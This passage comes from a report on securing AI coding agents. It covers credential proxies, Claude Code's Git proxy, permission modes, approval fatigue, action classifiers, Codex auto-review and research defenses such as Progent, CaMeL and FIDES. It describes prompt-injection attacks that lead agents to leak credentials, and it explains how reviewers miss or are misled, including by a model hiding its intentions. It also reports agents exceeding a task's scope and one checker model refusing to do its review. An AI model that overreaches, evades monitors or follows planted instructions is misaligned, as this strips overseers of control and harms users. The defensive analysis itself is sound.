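The protection also depends on how the user configures it. Anthropic provides no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each one. If the user doesn't specify which addresses may receive a key, the proxy adds it to requests for every address on the allowlist. If the user gives a pattern for finding the secret in a file and the pattern matches nothing, commands can normally read the real file. But a project's own settings cannot turn on the swap, so a malicious repository can't use it to have a real key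 sent somewhere.

A credential proxy stops an agent from copying a key but not from misusing it. If the key can delete a database, a hijacked agent can send a deletion request through the proxy, which will add the key. Checking individual requests helps limit this misuse. For example, Vercel's firewall can add a key only to requests for one operation at a service.

Another remedy is to give the agent a token with very few permissions, which also limits what it can do in the user's name. Cowork's session tokens have reduced rights, and Anthropic can revoke one without logging the user out.

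OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends the same division for developers who build their own agents. The key inside the sandbox can only connect that sandbox to OpenAI's service. Code the agent writes can read this key, so OpenAI advises keeping the application's more powerful key outside, changing keys regularly, and revoking any that may have leaked.

### Claude Code's Git proxy

Git is the program that most developers use to record and share changes to code, and GitHub is a website that hosts their projects. A developer's GitHub key often gives access to many projects, while an agent usually needs one. Claude Code's cloud sessions therefore send all GitHub operations through a dedicated proxy. To share a repair, a session goes through these steps:

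1. Git, running in the session's virtual machine, asks to push a branch, which means uploading a line of changes. It uses a credential that works only with the proxy.
2. The proxy verifies this credential and checks the operation.
3. If the operation is acceptable, the proxy replaces the credential with the user's real GitHub key and forwards the request.
4. GitHub carries out the push. The real key never enters the virtual machine.

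As of November 2026, Anthropic lists these rules:

| Request from the session | What the proxy does |
|---|---|
| Push changes to a branch | Forwards it, whichever branch it is |
| Delete a branch, or push a tag (a label for a version) | Refuses |
| Read issues in a project attached to the session | Forwards it with the real key |
| Read another project through GitHub's programming interface | Refuses |
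| Send a query in the GraphQL language | Refuses |

GraphQL is probably banned because its queries are hard to check. An ordinary request includes the project's name in its address, while GraphQL queries all go to the same address and put the details in the body. Some common GitHub commands rely on GraphQL, so they don't work in these sessions.

When Anthropic introduced the proxy in October 2025, the proxy also checked that a session pushed only to its configured branch. It no longer does, and Anthropic now tells users to protect important branches with GitHub's own rules. Without such rules, a hijacked agent could push a harmful change directly to the main branch. Users can also undo the proxy's main benefit by putting their own GitHub key in the session's environment variables, where any command can read it.

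### The example task with these controls

A developer could set up the repair so that the sandbox contains the repository but not the cloud credentials. A setup script installs the packages, and the sandbox can then connect only to the model's service and the Git proxy.

When the agent follows the planted instruction, its command finds no credentials file. If the developer had copied the file into the project by mistake, the command could read it, but the upload would fail because the outside address isn't on the allowlist. A cleverer attacker might have the file sent to an account at the model's service. The allowlist would permit that upload, and only a check on the account behind the request, like Cowork's, would stop it.

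Suppose the test also has to read sample data from the company's cloud storage. The developer could create a key that can only read the storage area holding that data, keep the key in a credential proxy, and set the proxy to allow only requests that fetch the data. A hijacked agent could then read the samples, but it couldn't steal the key or access the rest of the account.

If the credentials file were in the project by mistake, the agent could still push it through the Git proxy, and anyone could then read it if the project were public. The proxy's published rules cover the type of operation and the project, but not the contents of the files. To prevent this leak, the developer would need to run a separate scan for secrets before each push, or use a private project in which a person reviews changes before publishing them.

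## Who decides whether an action may go ahead?

An agent can do harm without leaving its sandbox. If it has to push code to a shared project, it can also push a bad change. Someone or something therefore has to judge individual actions. Until 2026, developers relied mostly on fixed rules and the user for this, but they now increasingly use a second model.

### Rules and permission modes

Claude Code has three kinds of permission rule. An allow rule lets a matching tool call run without a prompt, an ask rule makes the harness ask the user first, and a deny rule blocks the call. According to Anthropic, the harness checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first one that matches. A narrow rule has no priority over a broad one. If a user denies all `aws` commands but allows a harmless one, the harness still blocks it.

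Other products use a different order, which can change what the same rules do. Suppose a developer writes these two:

```yaml
allow: "git *"
ask:   "git push *"
```

When an ask rule and an allow rule both match a push, Claude Code prompts the user because it checks ask rules first. Docker's agent software checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules, so it would run the push without a prompt. A team that moved its rules from Claude Code to Docker's software could lose this safeguard without noticing.

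A permission mode is a setting that determines what happens to tool calls that no rule settles. The table lists Claude Code's modes, based on Anthropic's documentation from November 2026. The last column assumes the sandbox is off and no rule matches the upload.

| Mode | What runs without a prompt | The upload in the example task |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Reading project files, and commands that change nothing | The developer decides |
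| Accept edits | Also file edits and simple file commands inside the project | The developer decides |
| Plan | Exploration, with no edits until the user approves a plan | A classifier usually decides |
| Auto | Also project edits, and other actions that a classifier approves | A classifier decides |
| Don't ask | Whatever Manual mode runs without a prompt, and whatever the user has allowed in advance | Refused |
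| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | Runs |

Claude Code's deny rules apply in every mode. Even in bypass mode, it normally asks before it runs a command that it recognises as deleting the user's home folder. A project's settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so a stranger's repository can't switch off the prompts that way.

Codex separates the approval policy from the choice of sandbox. OpenAI lists three common policies. With `untrusted`, Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. With `on-request`, it asks only when it needs to go beyond the sandbox, and with `never` it doesn't ask at all.

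### Approval fatigue

Asking a person for approval works only if the person reads the request. People pay less attention when they have to approve many actions, which is called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval.

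A high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. If 3% of requests were bad, an attentive reviewer would also approve 97%. The contrast with plans is more suggestive because it shows that the same users object to some requests. But a developer may reject a plan because they prefer a different design rather than because the plan is dangerous.

Users' efforts to avoid prompts are clearer evidence that the prompts are a burden. As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any command that starts a Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

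OpenAI found the same habit among its own staff. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of staff allowed every command beginning with `python`. One person had permanently allowed a command that starts another copy of Codex with its protections off. Even if each prompt is sensible, frequent prompts can therefore make a system less safe because they drive users to switch the checks off.

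### How auto mode works

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March. In auto mode, a separate model called an action classifier takes over most of the user's approvals. Anthropic and its current documentation describe how a tool call passes through the system:

1. The harness applies the user's rules. It sets aside allow rules broad enough to run any program, because the most dangerous commands would otherwise never reach the classifier.
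2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, mostly run at once. Anthropic reasons that a developer can review these edits through version control. Edits to certain protected files, such as Git settings and shell start-up scripts, go to the classifier instead.
3. The classifier gives a one-word verdict on everything else. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking. If it does not object, the action runs.
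4. If it objects, the same model reads the same material again and reasons about it before deciding.
5. If the second verdict is also to block, the agent receives a refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The system uses two stages to save time and money. Most actions are harmless and need only one word of output, so it reasons only about the few that look suspicious.

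The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's file of standing instructions. The harness removes the agent's explanations, because they could sway the classifier with claims that the user had implicitly approved an action or that a file belonged to the agent. It also removes tool outputs, where planted instructions usually enter. In Anthropic's tests, adding the explanations and outputs made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions. Removing the user's messages as well made it miss even fewer of these actions, but it also blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

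Anthropic instructs the classifier to focus on what an action would do. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier should judge the script's contents. The instructions contain more than twenty rules for blocking actions, such as those that destroy data, weaken security or interfere with other people's work. They also contain a short list of exceptions, such as installing packages that the project already declares. Organisations can add to these lists and name the servers they trust.

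In a separate scan, before a tool result enters the agent's context, another model checks it for attempts to redirect the agent. If the model finds one, it leaves the content in place but adds a warning that the agent should treat the content with suspicion and return to the user's request.

In the example task, the scan might flag the planted instruction when the agent opens the file. If the agent follows the instruction anyway, the upload goes to the classifier because it is a shell command. The classifier receives the developer's request to repair a test and the agent's command to send credentials to an unknown address, but not the file's contents, and it should block the upload.

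In Anthropic's February exercise, the request to send the credentials came from the user, so it would have looked like consent to the classifier. Anthropic has since put sending secrets to outside addresses in a category that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

When an agent hands work to a subagent, the agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's context, so a task the user never requested would look authorised there. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent starts, each action the subagent takes, and the finished work. If it flags the finished work, the main agent still receives the subagent's report, with a security warning attached.

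Users can also influence the classifier by what they say. To approve an action that the classifier has blocked, a user has to name the specific thing that makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history a push would overwrite, so "you can force-push" is not enough. A restriction such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. But the classifier reads the restriction from the conversation, and summarizing the conversation may remove it, so Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a deny rule.

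### The March 2026 results

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its own employees, 52 real overeager actions, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data:

| Measure | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calls wrongly blocked | 8.5% (about 850) | 0.4% (about 40) |
| Real overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% (9 of 52) |
| Synthetic leaks missed | 1.8% (18) | 5.7% (57) |

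The second stage clears about 810 of the 850 ordinary calls that the first stage flags, but it also clears some dangerous calls. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

Nine misses out of 52 is a small sample. A standard 95% interval for a proportion *p* observed in *n* cases, the Wilson interval, is

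(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

with *z* = 1.96. For 9 out of 52 it runs from about 9% to 30%. The interval covers only chance. Anthropic collected the 52 cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so actions that nobody noticed are missing, and the classifier may find those harder or easier.

Because dangerous actions are rare, even a false-block rate of 0.4% can mean that most blocks are mistaken. If ten dangerous calls were mixed in with the 10,000 ordinary ones, the classifier would block about eight of the dangerous calls and 40 harmless ones, so only about one block in six would be justified. The mistaken blocks do little harm when the agent simply tries another route. But if users had to rule on every block, they might get into the habit of overriding them, as they did with prompts.

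### People compared with the classifier

Anthropic then measured how well people do the same job. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour Anthropic would measure. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything harmful.

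The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, and the classifier caught 89% of the same ones. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows from these figures:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
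| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having these testers review whatever the classifier allowed would have helped very little, since they caught only six of its 116 misses.

Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why more than four in five testers approved the command at the start. Some may not have recognised the danger. Others may not have cared much because they were working in a test environment, and a developer whose own database was at stake might look more closely.

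Anthropic also commissioned the study and used it to justify a change to its own product, though the gap is so large that modest bias in the set-up is unlikely to account for all of it. The study shows that the classifier beats people who approve dozens of prompts out of habit, but that is a low standard. It provides much less evidence about how the classifier compares with an experienced engineer who reads three important requests a day. In March, Anthropic itself called auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

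Data from real use also support the study's finding, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Deleting records from a live database is an example of serious harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The figures also cover only flagged sessions, and a model graded the harm.

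### Tests by outside organisations

Anthropic paid for two further tests of deliberate attacks. In the first, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo shared some of the attacks that the classifier missed, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic reports that the share of all attacks missed fell from 12% to 7%.

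The unseen attacks are the better evidence, because Anthropic could not tune the classifier to them. The classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. If its miss rate on these attacks had also started at 12%, it would have fallen to about 8%. The improvement therefore seems to carry over to new attacks, or at least to similar ones.

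The second test, by Trajectory Labs, covered 72 prompt injection scenarios, with ten attempts at each against every model:

| Product and setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude models in Claude Code, auto mode | 0% |
| Claude models in Claude Code, bypass mode | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The second row shows that the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without auto mode. The zero, which Anthropic presents as a result for auto mode, is therefore mainly evidence about the models. For Codex, automatic review seems to have prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

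If the 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the true rate below about 0.4% with 95% confidence. But ten attempts at the same scenario are not independent, and counting only the 72 scenarios raises the limit to about 4%. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and a determined attacker would adapt them to the current one. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time the results came out.

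Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but notes that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He doubts that any classifier can stop an attack in which a project's instructions tell the agent to run an ordinary-looking setup command that fetches a malicious package. He prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

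### The change of default

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. According to Anthropic's November documentation, recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, with some exceptions, such as for organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Unattended runs start in Manual mode, and the harness refuses any call that would need approval.

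Productivity was part of the case for the change. In *Running auto mode in production*, Vorwerck (2026) reports that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10% of sessions included a block, so the classifier intervenes fairly often in ordinary work. Vorwerck doesn't say how many of those blocks were justified.

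The classifier's policy has also changed. In March, Anthropic listed pushing code directly to a project's main branch among the actions to block. The November documentation lists it among the actions allowed by default, although the classifier still checks what the push contains. A developer who wants the old protection would now have to add an ask rule.

### Ambiguous requests

The most critical independent test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), used 128 requests that left the limits of the task unclear. The requests were to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or clear out stored files. In one, the user asks the agent to cancel old jobs within a range of ticket numbers that includes somebody else's job. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many targets they covered and how much was at stake. For each one, an answer key listed what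 the agent was allowed to change.

Ji and colleagues ran the requests in Claude Code's auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and examined 253 actions that changed something:

| Actions | Unsafe actions allowed | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81%) | 22 of 111 (20%) |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 64 of 91 (70%) | 22 of 69 (32%) |
| The 93 file edits that skipped it | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |

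The classifier did not check the edits because they were inside the project. When an agent could not find the command for deleting a stored object, it often opened the file that listed the objects and removed the entry. Overall, agents completed 29.7% of requests safely with no checks and 32.8% in auto mode.

One objection is that the test environment exaggerates the problem with file edits, because it kept its operational records in the project folder. Editing a local file does not normally delete anything from a real cloud service. Ji and colleagues answer that some teams control their servers through project files, so the gap is real for those teams.

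Ji and colleagues also stress that their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic measured accidental overreach in its employees' normal work, while Ji and colleagues deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Their result shows how well the classifier performs on a hard kind of request, but does not measure how often such requests come up.

A more basic objection is that the classifier could not have known the rules. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks in November with Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The three checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the out-of-scope actions. But 132 of the 143 actions broke rules that were not stated in the user's request or in anything the agent had read. For example, a request to delete old files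 for certain tickets did not say that the agent could delete only the user's own files.

Yang and colleagues then added one sentence to each request to state its limits, and submitted the same recorded actions to the checkers again:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
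| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

When the tasks were run again from the beginning with the added sentence, none of the three agents attempted an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Stating the limits therefore improved the check and also changed what the agents tried to do.

This reply explains most of the misses but doesn't fully excuse them. Anthropic instructs its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. By that standard, a classifier that cannot tell whose files an agent is about to delete should block the deletion or ask the user. Yang and colleagues also took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always complete and correct. A real user who could state every limit in advance would have a much easier problem.

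Using a more capable model as the checker did not solve the problem. For Codex and Qwen Code, stronger models approved about as many out-of-scope actions as before. For Claude Code, the number of out-of-scope actions approved fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because Claude Opus 5.5 refused to do the second stage of the review, and the harness blocks an action when it receives no verdict. The number of actions wrongly blocked in another set of 224 permitted actions rose from 23 to 134.

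The experiment also shows a drawback of hiding tool outputs from the classifier. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the output of an earlier command. In a common test procedure with the limits stated, checkers missed 60% of the out-of-scope cancellations when they could not read those outputs and 4% when they could. But reading the outputs would expose the classifier to planted instructions, a danger Yang and colleagues did not test. As a compromise, the harness could look up a few reliable facts itself. Claude Code already does this by showing the classifier the state of a project before a command that could discard unsaved work.

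### Codex's auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature for Codex in April 2026. Auto-review sends an action to a second model only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, for example to contact a new server or write outside the project. The table compares it with auto mode, based on OpenAI's *Auto-review* and Anthropic's documentation:

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's auto-review |
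|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Most shell commands, network requests and edits outside the project | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
| Tool outputs | Hidden from the classifier | Included in shortened form |
| The agent's messages to the user | Hidden | Included |
| Checking facts | The harness adds some, such as Git status | The reviewer can run read-only checks, but rarely does |
| Repeated refusals | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, the user decides | After 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends |

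Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 ran inside the sandbox without review. With manual approval, the user would have been prompted for each of the other 720. Instead, the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions. It caught 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. When the test also included other kinds of damage, such as deletion, it caught 90.2%. These figures are not directly comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which comes from real cases.

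In the example task, Codex's sandbox has no network access by default, so the upload would need a review. If the reviewer wrongly approved it, the credentials would leak, just as they would if Anthropic's classifier made the same mistake. The designs differ more in how they handle other commands. An unreviewed Codex command still runs under the sandbox's limits, whereas in auto mode with Claude Code's sandbox off, every command the classifier approves runs with the developer's full rights. Users can combine auto mode with the sandbox to get both protections.

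The drawback of Codex's design is that it doesn't review actions inside the sandbox, so an agent can ruin the project's own files without asking for approval. Trębacz and colleagues also warn that auto-review doesn't protect against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions, since it could make its requests look harmless. In their tests, attackers sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands.

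Codex also had the highest miss rate in the study by Yang and colleagues, partly because of how it combines two judgements. Its reviewer rates how clearly the user authorised an action and how much damage the action could do. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer rated 30 out-of-scope actions low for authorisation and medium for risk, and still approved 16 of them. Its stated reason was usually that the damage would be small or reversible, which may be sensible for a scratch file but not for a colleague's running job.

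### High-stakes changes

Neither company presents automatic review as a guarantee. OpenAI says automatic review should complement good sandbox design and monitoring. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

Some of the customers Vorwerck interviewed already work this way. When a session can change live servers, Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode and checks each tool call by hand. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

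Ask rules make this division practical because they still prompt the user in auto mode. A developer can let the classifier handle test runs and package installations, and use an ask rule to decide on each deployment personally. Someone who sees two prompts a day is more likely to read them than someone who sees two hundred, though no published study has tested people under those conditions. For actions that should never run, Anthropic recommends deny rules, which the harness applies before the call reaches the classifier.

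Both kinds of rule match the text of a command, so they can miss actions taken inside a script. A rule that requires approval for `git push` is not triggered when the agent runs a script that pushes code. A deny rule that protects a folder stops Claude's editing tools and common shell commands from writing there, but Anthropic warns that a script that opens the files itself can still change them. Only limits enforced by the operating system would stop that script.

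## Can fixed rules enforce permissions without relying on a model's judgement?

The permission rules in coding products match the text of a command, and a person or an action classifier decides the cases the rules don't cover. Several research groups have designed systems in which ordinary code decides whether to allow every call. The same call under the same rules then always gets the same decision, however persuasive an attacker's planted text is. Some of these systems check the call itself, while others keep untrusted text away from the planning model, track where data came from, or withdraw an agent's permissions once it no longer needs them.

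### Rules for each tool call

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a policy language for tool calls. Each rule names a tool, sets conditions on its arguments, and either allows or forbids the calls that match. The checker tries forbid rules first and then allow rules, and it blocks any call that matches neither. In simplified notation, a policy for the example task might be:

```
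allow read_file   when path is inside /home/dev/shop
allow write_file  when path is inside /home/dev/shop/src
allow run_tests   when folder is /home/dev/shop
```

No rule covers uploads, so the checker blocks the upload. It also blocks any attempt to read the credentials file with `read_file`. The agent receives an error message with the reason for the block and a reminder of the user's task, so it can continue the repair.

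Writing a policy by hand for every request would often take longer than the request itself. Progent therefore has a language model draft the policy from the user's request, before the agent has read anything else. The model can propose changes as the agent learns more, for example if a file shows that the test needs a database tool. Planted text could influence these later proposals, so Progent checks them with an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only if

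A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that it allows nothing new. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval. If the planted instruction leads the model to propose a rule allowing uploads, the solver finds a call that only the new policy allows, and the change has to wait. Shi and colleagues call this property monotonic confinement. In their tests, only 6% of updates were expansions.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) uses rules with a trigger, a check and a response. For example, a rule might be triggered when the agent is about to run code, and check whether the code contacts an unknown website. If it does, the rule can stop the agent, ask the user, run a set action, or have a model re-examine the plan, although this last option relies on a model's judgement again. AgentSpec allows any action that no rule covers, so a missing rule leaves a security hole. Progent 

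refuses such actions by default, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults recommends, so the result of a missing rule is a needless refusal.

Wang and colleagues gave a coding agent 750 risky instructions of 25 kinds. The agent tried to run 422 programs, and hand-written rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. Of the rest, 58 did not contain the flaw the instruction asked for, and excluding them raises the share to 91%. Results varied by type of risk, and the rules flagged only 3 of 25 side-channel programs. Checking the rules took about 3 milliseconds, compared with 25 seconds for an average run.

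Policies written in either language, like the rules in coding products, can miss what happens inside a call. The policy above allows `run_tests`, so if someone planted an upload in the project's test script, only a sandbox could stop it.

### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

Progent limits what a hijacked agent can do, but the model that chooses the tool calls still reads the planted instruction. In 2023, Willison proposed a pattern with two models to prevent this. A privileged model plans the work and calls tools without ever reading untrusted content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. The quarantined model's answers go into named variables, and the privileged model handles only the names.

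Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the example of summarising three emails and sending the summary to the user:

```
emails  = read_emails(number=3)
summary = query_llm("Summarise these", input=emails)
send_message(to=user, message=summary)
```

An instruction hidden in one of the emails cannot add a fourth call, because the model that plans the calls never reads it. The instruction can still corrupt the summary, for example by making the quarantined model return an empty one.

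In CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), the privileged model writes a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks every tool call against a policy that can take that origin into account. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) explains that if a sandbox permits email, a hijacked agent can hide sensitive data in a plausible message, whereas CaMeL can block the message because of where its contents came from. The paper also criticises the use of Python because some of the language's features make it hard to establish, before a program runs, how information will move through it.

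Even when the steps are fixed, an attacker can change the values used in them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL as a smart-home assistant. The owner asked it to give his daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. CaMeL carried out the planned steps, but untrusted text in the message changed the ID, so a stranger got access. A policy could require IDs to come from a trusted source, but it would also block the owner's genuine request, because the real ID arrived in the same message. The forged refund approval described earlier raises the same difficulty.

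### Labels that follow the data

Costa and colleagues built FIDES, an agent system that uses information-flow control. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is the set of people who may read the data. When a system combines two pieces of data, it joins their labels:

(*i*<sub>1</sub>, *R*<sub>1</sub>) ⊔ (*i*<sub>2</sub>, *R*<sub>2</sub>) = (*i*, *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub>)

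where *i* is T only if *i*<sub>1</sub> and *i*<sub>2</sub> are both T. One untrusted part makes the whole untrusted, and only people who may read every part may read the result. It is hard to tell which parts of its context influenced a model's output, so FIDES gives the output the combined label of everything in the context.

Two rules then determine whether a tool call may run:

- A consequential action, such as sending a message or making a payment, needs a trusted label.
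- Data may go only to a channel whose readers are all allowed to read it.

In the example task, suppose that the whole team may read the repository but outsiders can contribute to it, and that only the developer may read the credentials file. For an agent that reads everything directly into its context, the labels would change as follows:

| Step | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
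|---|---|---|
| The developer asks for the repair | (T, everyone) | (T, everyone) |
| The agent reads the file with the planted instruction | (U, team) | (U, team) |
| The agent reads the credentials file | (T, developer) | (U, developer) |
| The agent requests the upload | (U, developer) | The checker refuses the call |

The upload breaks both rules, and either violation would be enough to block it. The request has an untrusted label, and the developer does not own the outside address. In Anthropic's February exercise, the harmful instruction came from the user, so it could have been labelled trusted, and only the second rule would have stopped the leak.

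The labels also block the repair, because reading the repository makes the agent's context untrusted and editing the source code is a consequential action too. To avoid this, FIDES stores the untrusted parts of a tool result in variables and shows the planner only their names. A quarantined model could then write the corrected code into another variable, which the planner would pass to the editing tool. The policy could require the choice of tool and file to be trusted but accept untrusted contents. Costa and colleagues suggest the same arrangement for messages, with a trusted recipient and an untrusted body.

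Sometimes the planner has to learn something about the hidden data before it can continue, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model to answering yes or no, and it records this restriction in the answer's label. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because one bit is too small to hold an instruction, but the attacker may still be able to choose which answer the planner gets.

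### Rules about paths, and rights that expire

SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, uses mandatory access control, which applies central rules to every agent that the agents cannot change. It builds a graph of how information moves between users, agents, tools and databases during a request. Each tool has labels for properties such as how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trustworthy. One rule blocks any path from a tool that returns unfiltered external content to a tool that makes a sensitive change. The rule covers paths through several agents, so a hijacked agent cannot get around it by asking another agent to act.

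SEAgent allows any path that no rule forbids, so its protection depends heavily on how tools are labelled. In the example task, a tool that reads project files would probably be labelled local rather than external, so the rule would not apply. Another published rule protects private data, but only against a tool that sends email. The upload would probably go through unless the operator relabelled the file-reading tool or added a rule.

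After each request, SEAgent clears both the graph and the agents' contexts. If it kept them, an old web search could block an unrelated later request. If it cleared only the graph, a planted instruction could remain in an agent's context with no record of its origin. When a later request needs earlier material, SEAgent retrieves it and restores its links in the graph. The planted line in the progress file described earlier had no record of its origin.

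Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, addresses rights that outlast their purpose, like the network approval in the day-long session. His system, PORTICO, takes a written contract for each task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what it may never do. In his example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and then has to carry it over to a second:

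1. The agent starts with access to the first file, its test and the test command.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract doesn't cover them, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests the second file. The contract permits this, so PORTICO issues capabilities, which are unforgeable tokens for reading and writing that file.
4. The tests pass. PORTICO cancels the tokens and removes them from the options it shows the model.
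5. The agent tries an old token again, and PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

Only trusted events, such as a person's approval or a test run that PORTICO itself started, can end or renew a grant. A statement by the model that it has finished a step has no effect.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same tokens at the same times but never cancelled them. With the model Qwen3-Coder 30B, both versions completed all ten runs. The version without cancellation let the agent reuse an old token in all ten runs, while PORTICO allowed this in none.

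### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024, is the most common test for these designs. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. The benchmark plants an attacker's instruction in the data that an agent's tools return, and pairs each ordinary task with every attack goal from the same setting. Programs then check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Costa and colleagues used 97 ordinary tasks and 36 attack goals from AgentDojo.

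| Design | Agent's model | Successful attacks, without and with the design | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent (2025) | GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent (2025) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% → 0.5% | The same or slightly fewer |
| Progent (2025) | Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% → 0.3% | The same or slightly fewer |
| FIDES (2025) | GPT-4o | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
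| SEAgent (2026) | A ReAct agent | 39.1% → 0% | Measured only on other benchmarks |

The completion rates for FIDES are simple averages over the four settings. Its attack counts leave out cases that Costa and colleagues judged harmless or wrongly scored.

FIDES let no attacks through because of its policy checks. Without them it let 21 through, while an ordinary agent with the same checks let none through. But the ordinary agent completed only 42% of tasks, compared with 50% for FIDES, so hiding data, as FIDES does, mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under strict rules.

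Progent's 1.0% attack success rate was measured with every policy expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. Monotonic confinement offers no protection in that setting, so the figure mostly reflects how well GPT-4o drafts policies. The rate was 2.5% when Shi and colleagues kept the first draft fixed, and zero when a person reviewed the first draft and every expansion.

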